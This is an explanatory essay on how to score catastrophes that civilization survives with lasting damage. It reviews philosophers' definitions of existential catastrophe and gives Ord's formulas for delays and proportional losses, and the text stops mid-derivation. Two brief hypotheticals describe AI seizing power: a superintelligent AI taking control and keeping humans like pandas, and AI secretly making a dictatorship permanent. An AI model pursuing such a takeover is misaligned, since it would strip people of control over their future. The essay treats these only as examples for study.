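# Scoring catastrophes that civilization survives with lasting damage

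## What does it mean to survive a catastrophe and still lose part of the future?

A catastrophe does harm while it happens and may also change everything that comes after. Death tolls and estimates of lost output measure the immediate harm fairly well, but they contain little information about whether the survivors' descendants, a thousand or a million years on, live better or worse than they otherwise would have.

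Philosophers and risk researchers began studying that longer-run loss because they wanted to know how bad human extinction would be. Extinction is the easy case to score because the whole future is lost. A disaster that humanity survives is harder to score because civilization may rebuild and carry on much as before, or it may rebuild with worse governments or values and never correct them.

### Peace, a 99% war and extinction

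In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he held that the difference between the 99% war and extinction is "very much greater". This is because civilization began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion, so extinction would cut off nearly all of civilization's possible history.

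Classical utilitarians could accept this reasoning because they would count the happiness that extinction prevents. So could people who care less about the sum of happiness than about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world-wide community, because they believe the highest achievements lie in future centuries.

Parfit's argument assumes that the 1% who survive the war would go on to have the long history that extinction would prevent, but he offered no argument that they would. The philosophy paper *High risk, low reward*, which retells the story to criticise some later uses of it, does make the assumption explicit by stating that recovery from the 99% war would take centuries.

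Suppose, for illustration, that peace scores 100 and extinction scores 0. If the survivors of the 99% war recover, the war scores just under 100, and the drop from war to extinction is far larger than the drop from peace to war, as Parfit claimed. If their descendants settle into a permanently worse society that scores 40, the drop from peace to war is 60 points and the drop from war to extinction is 40. Most people would then be right that the first drop is larger, though few of them had this reason in mind. Parfit's ranking holds only if the survivors keep, on average, more than half of what the future would have been worth. People who care about justice and the arts have a particular reason to worry about lasting damage, because a civilization can go on for a very long time without making progress in either.

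### Three futures after one disaster

A war that killed 99% of people within a year would leave about 80 million alive. Here are three things that could happen next.

- In the delayed future, the survivors take five hundred years to regain their numbers, their science and their free institutions. After that, history runs as it would have done without the war.
- In the harsher future, population and industry come back just as quickly. But the warlords who held the first food stores have founded a hereditary ruling class, and nobody ever removes it.
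- In the empty future, harvests keep failing and the last survivors die within a generation.

One year after the war, the death count is the same in all three futures. A longer count would eventually distinguish the empty future, where everyone dies. The delayed and harsher futures differ in how good life is in each later year, which doesn't show up in the number of war victims or in the curves for population and industrial output.

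That difference can be enormous. If, purely for illustration, the value of the future is spread evenly over a billion years, a delay of five hundred years loses 0.00005% of it. If the ruling class makes every later year 30% worse, the harsher future loses about 30%, some 600,000 times as much.

### The basic terms

A civilization's *trajectory* is the path it takes over its whole future. In the philosophy dissertation *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) suggested picturing a set of graphs over time, showing wealth, technology, happiness, science and how well things are going overall. The last graph matters most for scoring, so *trajectory* here mostly means the amount of value realised at each time. The delayed and harsher futures have the same population graph but different value graphs. As Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Long-Term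 Trajectories of Human Civilization*, the choice of graphs is partly ethical. Someone who values average quality of life has less use for the population graph, while someone who cares most about the worst off will want a graph of inequality.

A *trajectory change* is a very long-lasting shift in how good the future is at each time. If the survivors' children come to regard slavery as normal, and no later generation abolishes it, the trajectory has changed. Beckstead counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change, and so does *Trajectory change*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. A narrower sense of the term excludes changes in whether there is a future at all, which is more convenient for comparing those changes with changes in how good the future is.

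*Full recovery* means that civilization returns to the course it would otherwise have taken, apart from a delay. If it rebuilds its cities but its future is harsher than it would have been without the catastrophe, it has not fully recovered.

*Clean extinction* is the end of humanity with no successor civilization, as when an asteroid kills everyone. The word "clean" is needed because Beckstead uses "humanity" to include any valuable successors, and Baum and colleagues likewise count civilizations led by beings that humans have engineered, biological or not. Under these definitions, a civilization could outlive the last human being.

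An *existential catastrophe* destroys all or most of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone survives it. The paper *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a superintelligent AI that takes control and creates a nearly worthless future, but conserves some humans as people have conserved giant pandas. People disagree about how much potential must be lost for the term to apply.

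*Lock-in* occurs when civilization enters a state, or the pull of a state, that it is extremely unlikely ever to escape. For example, if rival groups divide up the star systems and each can defend its share even against a much better-resourced attacker, the first division could last indefinitely. Ordinary path dependence is weaker. In Beckstead's example, typists keep the QWERTY keyboard largely because so many people have already learned it, but they could still replace it with some effort.

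Two more terms describe the cases in between. A *survived catastrophe* is a disaster after which an intelligent civilization still exists, whatever happens to it later. *Lasting damage* is the part of the harm that persists for a large share of the future. In the harsher future, the permanent 30% loss is lasting damage, but the five centuries of rebuilding are too short to count.

### From astronomical waste to trajectory change

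The best-known argument for putting existential risk first began as an argument about delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost while civilization delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He called this loss "astronomical waste." The supercluster contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each supported ten billion biological humans, every second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ potential lives. If minds ran on computers instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

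Bostrom argued from this estimate that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, and human choices could realistically shift the date of settlement by only years or decades, whereas never settling would lose everything. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. He concluded that for standard utilitarians, the instruction to maximise total welfare simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!" By the same arithmetic, a civilization that recovers fully loses almost nothing on this scale, even if recovery takes centuries.

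Bostrom's definition of existential risk already included, besides extinction, anything else that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life from Earth. But a permanent loss of a tenth or a hundredth of the future's value would hardly count as drastic, and the maxim did not cover it.

Beckstead agreed that the far future matters most but questioned the last step. In his account, the case for reducing existential risk depends on the facts that the future could be overwhelmingly good and that an existential risk of x% takes x% off its expected value. By the same reasoning, anything else that makes the whole future better by some fraction is worth that fraction, and he thought that teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might have such an effect. An action that makes the future one millionth better is worth about as much as one that removes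 a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. He therefore defended the broader thesis that what matters most, in expectation, is doing what is best for the general trajectory of humanity's descendants over millions, billions and trillions of years. The EA Forum entry bases its account of the term on an essay of May 2013, in which he applied this adjustment directly to the astronomical waste argument.

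Trajectory changes also differ from acceleration. Beckstead noted that if Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so the invention mainly made its benefits arrive sooner. The US Constitution is a better example of a trajectory change, because it could easily have been a different document and was hard to change once it existed.

Beckstead thought it reasonable to presume, in general, that later generations will repair the flaws they inherit, but he gave two exceptions. People whose values have shifted may not see a flaw as a flaw, and some arrangements become so entrenched that replacing them takes more effort than it is worth. The harsher future could easily involve both. After twenty generations, both the rulers and the ruled may think a hereditary elite is natural, and an elite that controls the food supply is hard to remove.

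He was more cautious about what to do. Nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life, so he thought it unpromising to guess in detail how to bring about a particular small trajectory change. He still considered reducing existential risk potentially the most attractive way to shape the far future. In a reply quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, Bostrom defended the older concept of existential risk as most useful to the extent that likely futures divide sharply into very good ones and very bad ones.

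Beckstead argued that smaller lasting changes could matter but did not show how large they were, which later authors tried to do. Baum and colleagues sorted possible futures into four classes: a continued status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and expansion into space. They criticized earlier writers for ranking priorities without much careful empirical study of the trajectories. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* represents the future as a single curve of value over time, where the area under the curve is the total value.

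*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) compares the value of making survival certain with the value of improving the futures in which humanity survives. Its example assumes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding near-term catastrophe and that the future after survival is 10% as good as the best feasible one. Making survival certain would add 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% of the missing 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. The numbers are illustrative, though close to MacAskill's own views, and the comparison measures only the room for improvement. He regards the difficulty of improving surviving futures as the strongest argument against his position.

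*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a hypothetical case in which removing a risk of extinction would do lasting damage. Advanced bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all times. The expected value is 99% of what a safe and free future would be worth without the government, and 95% with it. Someone who considers only the risk of extinction would choose the government, even though it lowers the expected value by four percentage points. The numbers are stipulated, so the case isn't evidence about what a world government would actually do, but it shows that a permanent loss of a few percent can outweigh a small chance of losing everything.

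### The assumption that the far future counts

This scoring uses the working assumption that value in the far future counts, and counts no less because it comes later. Baum and colleagues note that some ethical theories reject this assumption because they discount the future or give weight only to people who already exist. We test how much depends on this assumption in later sections.

Bostrom considered a version of the view that puts existing people first. Unless people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the settlement of space, they would lose an average of about 40 years of life each if humanity went extinct. That would be a very large disaster, broadly comparable to world poverty or disease. On this view, the 99% war would already cause about 99% of the loss from extinction, and extinction would add only the last 1%. The delayed future and the harsher one would also be almost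 equally bad, since almost everyone who would live under the ruling class is not yet born.

Scoring full recovery as roughly 0% lost also assumes that civilization, once rebuilt, can expect to last a long time. In the simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, every century has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction. At a risk of 20% per century, the expected future is worth only four centuries like the present one. At 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand. A permanent 30% reduction in value removes 30% of the expected future's value at either risk level, but the loss from a delay depends on the risk. As an illustration, the model can be extended to include five centuries of rebuilding that have no value of their own. At 20% risk per century, civilization has only about a one-in-three chance of surviving them, so the delay removes two thirds of the expected future's value even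 if recovery would then be full. At 0.1%, the delay removes about half a percent.

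## When does lasting damage count as an existential catastrophe?

In the harsher future, a hereditary ruling class makes every later year 30% worse. Most definitions of existential catastrophe would exclude this, so anyone using them to add up existential risks would count it as zero. Writers have defined existential catastrophe as extinction, a large loss of actual value, a large loss of expected value, or the destruction of humanity's potential. Greaves (2023) compares these definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. She prefers the one based on expected value, but thinks it matters more that people make clear which definition they are using.

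### Extinction only

The US Congress chose the narrowest definition in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The act defines an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction," as quoted by Pielke in *Global Existential Risks*.

Even this definition needs two qualifications. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will one day be unable to support life, so Greaves counts only premature extinction. Like Beckstead, she also includes humanity's valuable successors, so extinction means the end of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth, wherever it lives by then.

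The repaired definition still excludes every catastrophe that humanity survives, including some that worry analysts about as much as extinction does. Greaves mentions a war or pandemic that leaves a small population living at subsistence level that never regains advanced technology. She also mentions extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support without hastening extinction.

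A definition that counts only extinctions can also date the catastrophe wrongly. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It rules for thousands of years, until ash from a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. That definition would date the catastrophe to the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord date it to the takeover, because humanity could not escape after that and something was bound to kill everyone eventually.

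People with different values can agree on whether extinction has happened. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) list precise definitions and room for plural values among the general challenges in studying existential risk. It is hard to have both here. Defining existential catastrophe as extinction is fairly precise, but it leaves out outcomes that people with many different values would call catastrophic. Including those outcomes requires someone to judge how much value they destroy. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend the term "extinction risk" when a writer means only extinction.

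### Value lost in fact and value lost in expectation

Greaves measures the value of humanity's future by how much value would disappear if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. She defines an existential catastrophe as any event that removes a large fraction of that value, whether or not anyone survives. Because this measure is a difference between two outcomes, it doesn't require deciding which outcome has a value of zero.

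The yardstick is useful only to people who think early extinction would be enormously bad. Some views in population ethics, and views that give very strong priority to reducing suffering, don't clearly imply that it would be. People who hold these views may still regard a permanent global tyranny as a catastrophe, but they would need to compare it with something other than early extinction.

One version of the definition uses the value the future turns out to have. On this version, nobody living just after a global takeover could be certain that it was an existential catastrophe, since the regime might collapse within a decade. It also implies that helping a stranger across the road would count as an existential catastrophe if it slightly changed who was born later and one of those people founded a permanent dictatorship a century from now. Greaves finds this a little strange but harmless.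 Leaving the stranger at the kerb would have been just as likely to lead to disaster, so you would have had no reason to act differently.

Almost all the harm done by a permanent dictatorship falls on later generations. A rule that counted only the harm belonging to the event itself, as people count the deaths in the Boxing Day tsunami as part of the tsunami, would therefore exclude the takeover along with the road crossing.

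Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe by its effect on *expected value*, the average value of all the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. An event qualifies if it causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves turns this into a test, which in simplified notation is:

EV − EV(C) > α × [EV − EV(X)]

Here EV is the expected value of the future on present evidence, EV(C) is its expected value if the event C happens, and EV(X) is its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. C is an existential catastrophe if it removes more than a fraction α of the expected value that extinction would remove. Greaves suggests 90% for α and says that 50% would also be reasonable.

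Suppose the expected future is worth 100 and extinction 0. At an α of 50%, an existential catastrophe is anything that leaves a future worth less than 50, and at 90%, less than 10. The harsher future is worth 70, so a catastrophe that leads to it does not qualify at either level.

### What is humanity's potential?

Most of the literature defines existential catastrophe by the loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom's definition, probably the most cited, covers premature extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord shortened this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's explanation that a collapse can qualify even if a remote chance of recovery remains. Ord left the thresholds vague and deliberately did not specify how the set of possible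 futures determines our potential.

One way to define potential is as the value of the best future still possible. Greaves tests this definition with a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch." A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it.

Suppose that a free future is worth 100, whether or not a dictatorship comes first, and that a future under the regime is worth 5. The best possible future is worth 100 both before and after the takeover, so by this measure humanity has lost nothing. But the expected value has fallen by 94%, from 100 to 5.95, because there is now a 99% chance of 5 and a 1% chance of 100. That loss passes the test even with α at 90%. Greaves concludes that a measure of potential must account for how likely the good futures are, as well as whether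 they remain possible. She adds that almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible, since even after extinction a random quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom of humanity back in place.

Ord also considered measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this too. By this measure, a regime that would fall if everyone went on strike on the same day has destroyed almost no potential, even if nobody will ever manage to organise the strike. The measure assumes that everyone does strike, because that is the best course of action. But people worry about dictatorships precisely because they do not expect humanity to act so well. Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is the same as expected value, and that calling it expected value would be less confusing.

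The two ideas can still differ when people take potential to mean the best that humanity could achieve. Ord says that if our potential greatly exceeds the present state of civilization, merely making the present state permanent would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child does not suffer immediately, but the long-term result may be catastrophic. In *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, Arepo (2022) objects that this puts extinction in the same category as a civilization that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies but never spreads to the stars.

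On an expected-value definition, whether that civilization has suffered a catastrophe depends on what people had reason to expect. Suppose spreading to the stars is worth 100 and staying on Earth is worth 10. If the chance of spreading was 90%, the expected value was 91, and an event that confines everyone to Earth removes 89% of it. If the chance was only 5%, the expected value was 14.5, and the same event removes 31%. The best possible future falls from 100 to 10 in both cases.

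### A catastrophe that nobody can detect

Expected value depends on probabilities, which can change simply because people learn something. Readers raised this problem in a 2015 online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, *existential risk and existential hope definitions*. If astronomers discover that a comet is almost certain to hit the Earth, the expected value of the future drops sharply, so the discovery itself seems to qualify as a catastrophe. One reader remarked that people could then keep expected value high by not looking into existential risks. One of the report's authors replied that they had specified objective probabilities to rule this out. The comet was already on its way, so the discovery did not change the objective probability of an impact.

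Greaves examines the problem through a case called "Secret lock-in," in which a dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for almost everyone. People organise a resistance and reasonably hope to win within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner circle knows. Greaves thinks the catastrophe happens at the takeover, even if people later learn that the regime is permanent.

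Whether a definition gives this answer depends on how EV(C) is calculated. One method, *conditioning*, is to assume that the event happens and update all other beliefs as one would on learning of it. The other, *counterfactual imaging*, is to work out what the event would cause while leaving everything before it unchanged. For example, a low barometer reading is a sign of a storm, so someone who conditions on a low reading should expect worse weather. With counterfactual imaging, they would instead consider the effects of pushing the needle down by hand, which wouldn't change the weather.

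Suppose the resistance thinks there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent. A permanent regime is worth 5 and a temporary one leads to a future worth 100, so the expected value is 90.5. Now suppose somebody publishes documents that seem to prove the regime is permanent.

- With conditioning, people who read the documents become practically certain that the regime is permanent. The expected value drops to about 5, a loss of 94%, and the publication counts as an existential catastrophe.
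- With imaging, the documents cannot make a temporary regime permanent. In 90% of the possibilities the regime is still temporary and the documents are misleading. The expected value stays at 90.5, and the publication is not a catastrophe.

Greaves therefore prefers imaging, though she admits that one could accept the other answer without making bad decisions. The other answer would give nobody a good reason to suppress the documents, because people cannot lower their chance of learning bad news about the regime without also lowering their chance of learning good news.

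Imaging also requires a full description of the event. If the event is just "a dictatorship takes power", and people beforehand had reason to think such a regime had a 10% chance of becoming permanent, the takeover lowers the expected value from 100 to 90.5 and does not qualify as an existential catastrophe. If the event is "a dictatorship takes power with technology that makes it permanent", the expected value falls to 5 and the takeover qualifies. The second description can be true even if nobody in the resistance knows it. Anyone who scores a survived catastrophe therefore has to say which features belong to the scenario and which remain uncertain.

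Greaves's main alternative is to use objective chances, which do not depend on what anybody knows. When the regime installs its technology, the chance of escape falls almost to zero, and a later discovery cannot lower it much further. She means chances at the level of ordinary history and politics, as when President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even." But the same outcome may have different chances at the levels of physics, biology and the social sciences, and it is unclear which level should count. Greaves weakly favours probabilities based on the evaluator's evidence.

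Evidence-based probabilities create a problem for judging past catastrophes. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known about it since. The expected value calculated in 2023 already includes the loss, so assuming that the takeover happened doesn't change it. Greaves suggests judging such an event by the evidence available before it happened.

### Just above and just below the threshold

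Suppose four possible catastrophes each have a 1% chance of happening, and no two can happen together. The table gives an invented loss for each, as a percentage of the loss from extinction.

| Loss if it happens | Existential at α = 50%? | Existential at α = 90%? | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | No | No | 0.30% |
| 49% | No | No | 0.49% |
| 51% | Yes | No | 0.51% |
| 95% | Yes | Yes | 0.95% |

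The catastrophes that remove 49% and 51% of the future are almost equally bad, but at an α of 50%, only the larger one adds to total existential risk, by one percentage point. A government that reduced the larger loss from 51% to 49% could report that it had eliminated an existential risk, although it had barely improved the future. Raising α to 90% excludes both catastrophes and lowers total existential risk from 2% to 1%, even though the catastrophes are the same.

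Ord's wording could support either number. He says such a catastrophe destroys "the greater part" of our potential and leaves very little. The greater part could be 51%, but if very little remains, the loss must be closer to 90%. Convergence Analysis favours the stricter reading and would change Ord's definition to the destruction of the "vast majority" of humanity's potential. It calls smaller permanent losses "non-existential trajectory changes" and notes that this does not make them unimportant.

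Greaves accepts that any value of α is somewhat vague or arbitrary. She considers this desirable, because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. This is a good answer if the question is what the term means. People can talk usefully about mountains without agreeing on how high a hill must be to count as one, and they can treat losses of 49% and 51% alike as borderline cases. But this doesn't make a count of existential catastrophes a good measure of harm. The count still gives no weight to a 30% loss, which is clearly below the boundary, and full weight to any loss clearly above it, such as 95%.

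Arepo uses the same comparison to argue for replacing the categories. On this view, sharp categories suit things that differ in kind, such as plants and animals, but mountains and hills differ mainly in size. Catastrophes likewise differ in how much expected value they remove, so it makes sense to estimate that amount directly.

A continuous score does this by weighting each catastrophe by the fraction of value it removes, as in the last column of the table. The total is 2.25%, and calculating it doesn't require choosing α. If an analyst mistakes a 49% loss for a 51% loss, the total changes by only 0.02 percentage points. Both the score and the threshold test require estimates of probability and value, and real estimates are much harder to obtain than the invented ones used here. But the threshold test discards most of the information in those estimates.

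*Beyond Existential Risk* keeps a threshold but sets it much lower. It proposes that people who care about the long term should work on "grand challenges", events around which human decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. This threshold depends on probability as well as severity. The 30% catastrophe in the table would qualify if good decisions could remove about a third of its 1% chance. This cut-off is less harmful than an α of 50% for choosing what to work on, because anything it excludes makes only a small difference to the expected future.

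### Permanence and later escape

Bostrom's definition requires the loss to be permanent, and Ord intends the same, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition does not. Greaves illustrates the effect of dropping this requirement with a deliberately unrealistic case, "Short-lived astronomical suffering." A powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people in this century, more than the expected number who will live after 2200, and tortures them all their lives. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life goes on as before. If there are enough victims, the sadist has reduced expected value by as much as extinction would.

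Greaves includes permanence in her preferred definition to exclude cases like this, because the catastrophes people actually worry about do not have this form. She describes a trade-off between a narrower definition, which directs attention to the important cases, and a broader one, which is simpler and covers more possibilities. Permanence makes no difference to adding up total harm, since a very large temporary loss can equal a smaller permanent one. It does matter for identifying lasting damage, because the sadist's victims suffer terribly but later generations are no worse off.

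"Permanent" can mean two things. If we add up all value from the present onwards, even the sadist's crime is a permanent loss, because the total will always be smaller than it would have been. Greaves also describes a more useful test, which is to ask at each later date whether the future from then on is worth much less than it would have been. The sadist's crime fails this test after 2200, but the dictatorship with a 1% escape hatch passes it at the time of the takeover, because the outlook for every later period is far worse than before.

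No real dictatorship is certain to last forever, so none would count as permanent in the literal sense. Arepo points out that if "unrecoverable" means only that recovery is unlikely, recoverable and unrecoverable states differ by degree. In *The Precipice*, Ord expects even very durable dystopias to end eventually, and thinks humanity would then be more likely to collapse or go extinct than to fulfil its potential. Arepo infers that most of the harm from such a regime comes from humanity dying out too early on Earth, so analysts could treat it as a risk of premature extinction. Arepo acknowledges that this argument doesn't work for a regime that rules the universe until the universe ends.

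Cotton-Barratt and Ord discuss a regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. If humanity does escape, Bostrom's definition gives an awkward result, because an existential catastrophe is supposed to be a permanent loss and the escape shows that this one was not. Cotton-Barratt and Ord resolve this by calling the regime's takeover an existential catastrophe and the escape an *existential eucatastrophe*, an event after which there is much more expected value than before. In the example with the narrow escape hatch, the takeover lowers expected value from 100 to 5.95, and a successful uprising raises it to 100 again. Greaves likes this description because it preserves the fact that people had every reason, on the evidence at the time, to prevent the takeover, even though it did far less harm in the end than they had expected.

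The same approach allows for two catastrophes in a row. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that if the regime later closes the escape hatch, humanity loses most of the expected value it had left. That is true only if life under the regime is bad enough. If a future under the regime is worth 5, closing the hatch lowers expected value from 5.95 to 5, a loss of only 16%. If it is worth 0.5, expected value falls from about 1.5 to 0.5. That is a loss of two thirds, so it counts as a second existential catastrophe at an α of 50%, although it removes only about one point of the original 100.

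## How can a damaged future be measured against extinction?

A continuous score needs a figure for how much of the future each catastrophe would remove. Five lost centuries, a ruling class that never falls and the end of humanity don't obviously belong on one scale. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* makes them comparable by graphing value over time. He wrote the chapter mainly to compare ways of improving the future, but each improvement has an opposite, and the same formulas with the signs reversed measure damage.

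### The area under the curve

Ord writes v(t) for the value of humanity at time t, which is easiest to think of as value per year. The present is time 0, so v(0) is the value of a year at today's level. Humanity's future ends at time τ (the Greek letter tau), so τ is also the length of the future in years, and v(τ) is the value per year at the very end. The total value of the future, V, is the area under the curve from 0 to τ. If v̄ is the average value per year, then

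V = v̄ × τ

The meaning of v depends on one's moral theory. For a classical utilitarian, v is all the happiness at a given time minus all the suffering. Other people could subtract something for inequality, or add something for art, knowledge or the environment.

Suppose that today's value is 1 unit a year, that it soon climbs to 10 units a year and stays there, and that humanity lasts for a million years, which Ord gives as the rough lifespan of a typical species. Ignoring the short climb, V is 10 million units. Extinction today would remove all of them, so it scores 100%. Any other event scores the units it removes divided by 10 million. If humanity died out after 500,000 years, the score would be 50%.

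The score measures how bad an event would be if it happened. As in the earlier table of four catastrophes, the event's probability is a separate factor.

### Delays and slow-downs

A *delay* moves the rest of the curve to the right. Suppose a catastrophe holds civilization at today's level for 500 years, after which history continues as it would have done. How much value is lost depends on what eventually ends humanity.

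The end date may be fixed, for example because the sun burns out or an asteroid hits. In that case humanity spends 500 extra years at 1 unit and misses 500 years at 10 units. For a delay of d years,

loss ≈ [v(τ) − v(0)] × d

The loss is 9 × 500 = 4,500 units, or 0.045% of the future.

But humanity may also bring about its own end, perhaps by inventing a weapon that soon kills everyone. A delay would then postpone the invention too. Every later year would still happen, and there would be 500 additional years at today's level. The formula becomes

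loss ≈ −v(0) × d

This is a gain of 500 units, or 0.005%. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* compares the reverse case to an album on which every song is better than the last. Skipping an early track gets you to the great songs sooner, but you hear one fewer good song. A delay is like playing an early track for longer.

Nobody knows whether the end will come at a fixed date or move with progress. Ord's examples of ends that would move with progress include nuclear war, exhausted resources and a slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence. He points out that if the final years are ten times as good as present ones, advancing progress is worthwhile on average as long as the chance of a fixed end date is above 10%. A delay is harmful on average above the same threshold. If the two kinds of end are equally likely, the 500-year delay reduces the future's value by 0.02% on average.

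Ord notes that a permanent tyranny raises the same question. If a regime could make itself permanent only with some future surveillance technology, a general delay to progress would also delay its takeover.

These figures assume that life during the delay is as good as it is today. Ord fills the gap with a flat line at v(0), which is a natural choice for a small delay to progress but an optimistic one for the centuries after a collapse. If the 500 years had no net value, the delay would reduce the score by 0.05% with a fixed end date and not at all with a moving one. If they were bad enough to count as −1 unit a year, the reduction would be 0.055% with a fixed end date and 0.005% with a moving one, which is still small because a million good years follow.

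A *slow-down* stretches the curve sideways, so that every stage of history takes longer by some fraction s. With a fixed end date,

loss ≈ [v(τ) − v̄] × s × τ

In the example, suppose value rises in a straight line from 1 to 10 over the first thousand years and then stays at 10. If progress takes 1% longer, the climb lasts ten extra years and humanity loses 45 units of value, or about 0.0005% of the total. The loss is small because civilization spends almost all its time on the plateau, where there is no more progress to slow down. If value instead rose steadily from 1 to 19 over the whole million years, V would still be 10 million, but the same slow-down would reduce it by 0.9%. The loss can therefore depend far more on the shape of the curve than on the size of the slow-down.

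With a moving end date, a slow-down of 1% makes the whole future 1% longer and 1% more valuable. This result is suspect because it assumes the slower pace lasts for all of history. If survivors eventually recover whatever made their ancestors progress faster, the slow-down ends and the catastrophe amounts to a delay. Ord notes that people invented agriculture independently in at least five parts of the world, so they could probably invent it again. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once, so survivors may be less likely to reinvent it.

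### Fixed and proportional losses

A delay changes when things happen. Other damage makes each year worse. The simplest case is a *fixed loss*, which lowers the curve by the same amount every year. If the yearly amount is a,

loss = a × τ

A permanent loss of 0.5 units a year removes 500,000 units, or 5% of the future. Destroying a species, an ecosystem or a great work of art would be a fixed loss for people who think such things have value in proportion to how long they last. The amount lost each year would stay the same even if civilization grew a thousandfold.

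Ord calls a proportional loss a *diminution*. It makes every year worse by the same fraction, k:

loss = k × v̄ × τ

A permanent 20% reduction removes 2 million of 10 million units. It could come from worse health, worse institutions, or values that lead people to make worse choices with their resources. The hereditary ruling class in the harsher future causes a 30% reduction.

The table shows the scores in the original example, in a future a thousand times longer, and in one with a plateau ten times higher.

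| Damage | 1 million years at 10 units | 1 billion years at 10 units | 1 million years at 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500-year delay, fixed end date | 0.045% | 0.000045% | 0.05% |
| 500-year delay, moving end date | gain of 0.005% | gain of 0.000005% | gain of 0.0005% |
| 0.5 units lost every year | 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Every year 20% worse | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% worse for 10,000 years only | 0.2% | 0.0002% | 0.2% |
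| Extinction now | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The number of units lost to a delay with a fixed end date depends on how high the curve rises but not on how long the future lasts, so the loss is a smaller share of the total when the future is longer. A fixed loss grows with the length of the future but not with its height, so its share shrinks as the future gets better. The loss from a slow-down grows with length and with the gap between the final and average value per year. The losses from diminution and extinction grow in proportion to both length and height, so their scores stay the same in every column. This is useful because length and height are among the hardest things to know about the future.

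The diminution has to last, though. A 20% diminution that ends after 10,000 years removes at most 2 units a year, or 0.2% of the original future in total, and slightly less if it begins during the climb. Ord suggests calling a change lasting if it persists for at least a tenth of humanity's future, though he admits that any exact cut-off is arbitrary. In the example, a tenth is 100,000 years, and a 20% diminution of that length removes 2%.

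Damage may also fade gradually, which Ord represents with a decay curve. If damage starts at 20% and halves every thousand years, its score is about 0.03%. If it halves every 100,000 years, the score is about 2.9%. Misjudging persistence by a factor of a hundred therefore throws the score off by about the same factor, even if the estimate of the initial damage is perfect.

The score also depends on what would have happened without the catastrophe. If a similar ruling class would have taken over 200 years later anyway, the catastrophe is responsible for only 200 years of its rule, and a diminution that would score 20% if permanent scores at most 0.004%. Ord considers this a serious challenge for many attempts to improve the future permanently, because somebody else might make the same improvement later. He thinks it is much less of a problem for existential risk reduction, because an existential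 catastrophe is irreversible, or nearly so, by definition. Greaves and Tarsney (2023) similarly argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that extinction has a clear mechanism that makes its effects permanent, whereas most attempts to influence the far future in other ways depend on speculation about very long chains of causes. The score of 100% for extinction is therefore much more secure than the score of 20% for a supposedly permanent diminution.

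Ord compares improving the future with reducing existential risk by asking how much each multiplies the future's expected value. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the dangers of the near future. Raising that chance to 81% multiplies the expected value by 81/80, a gain of 1.25%. Making every later year 1.25% better would add the same expected value.

For this comparison, he assumes that no value remains after an existential catastrophe. He adds that the results would barely change if a tenth of the value remained, which he thinks is about the most that could. The same simplification would be badly wrong for milder damage. A catastrophe that makes every later year 20% worse leaves 80% of the value, so treating it as a total loss would overstate the harm fivefold.

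### A permanently higher risk of extinction

Survivors might live as well as people would have without the catastrophe, but in a more dangerous world. They may have inherited weapons that nobody can dismantle, for example, or lost the ability to deflect asteroids. The value curve would look the same for as long as humanity lasted, but it would probably end sooner.

Ord leaves a full treatment of risk to later work. The model with the same risk in every century, from *High risk, low reward*, is enough for a simple calculation, and it works just as well with years. If r is the yearly risk of extinction, the chance of surviving one year is (1 − r), the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of future years:

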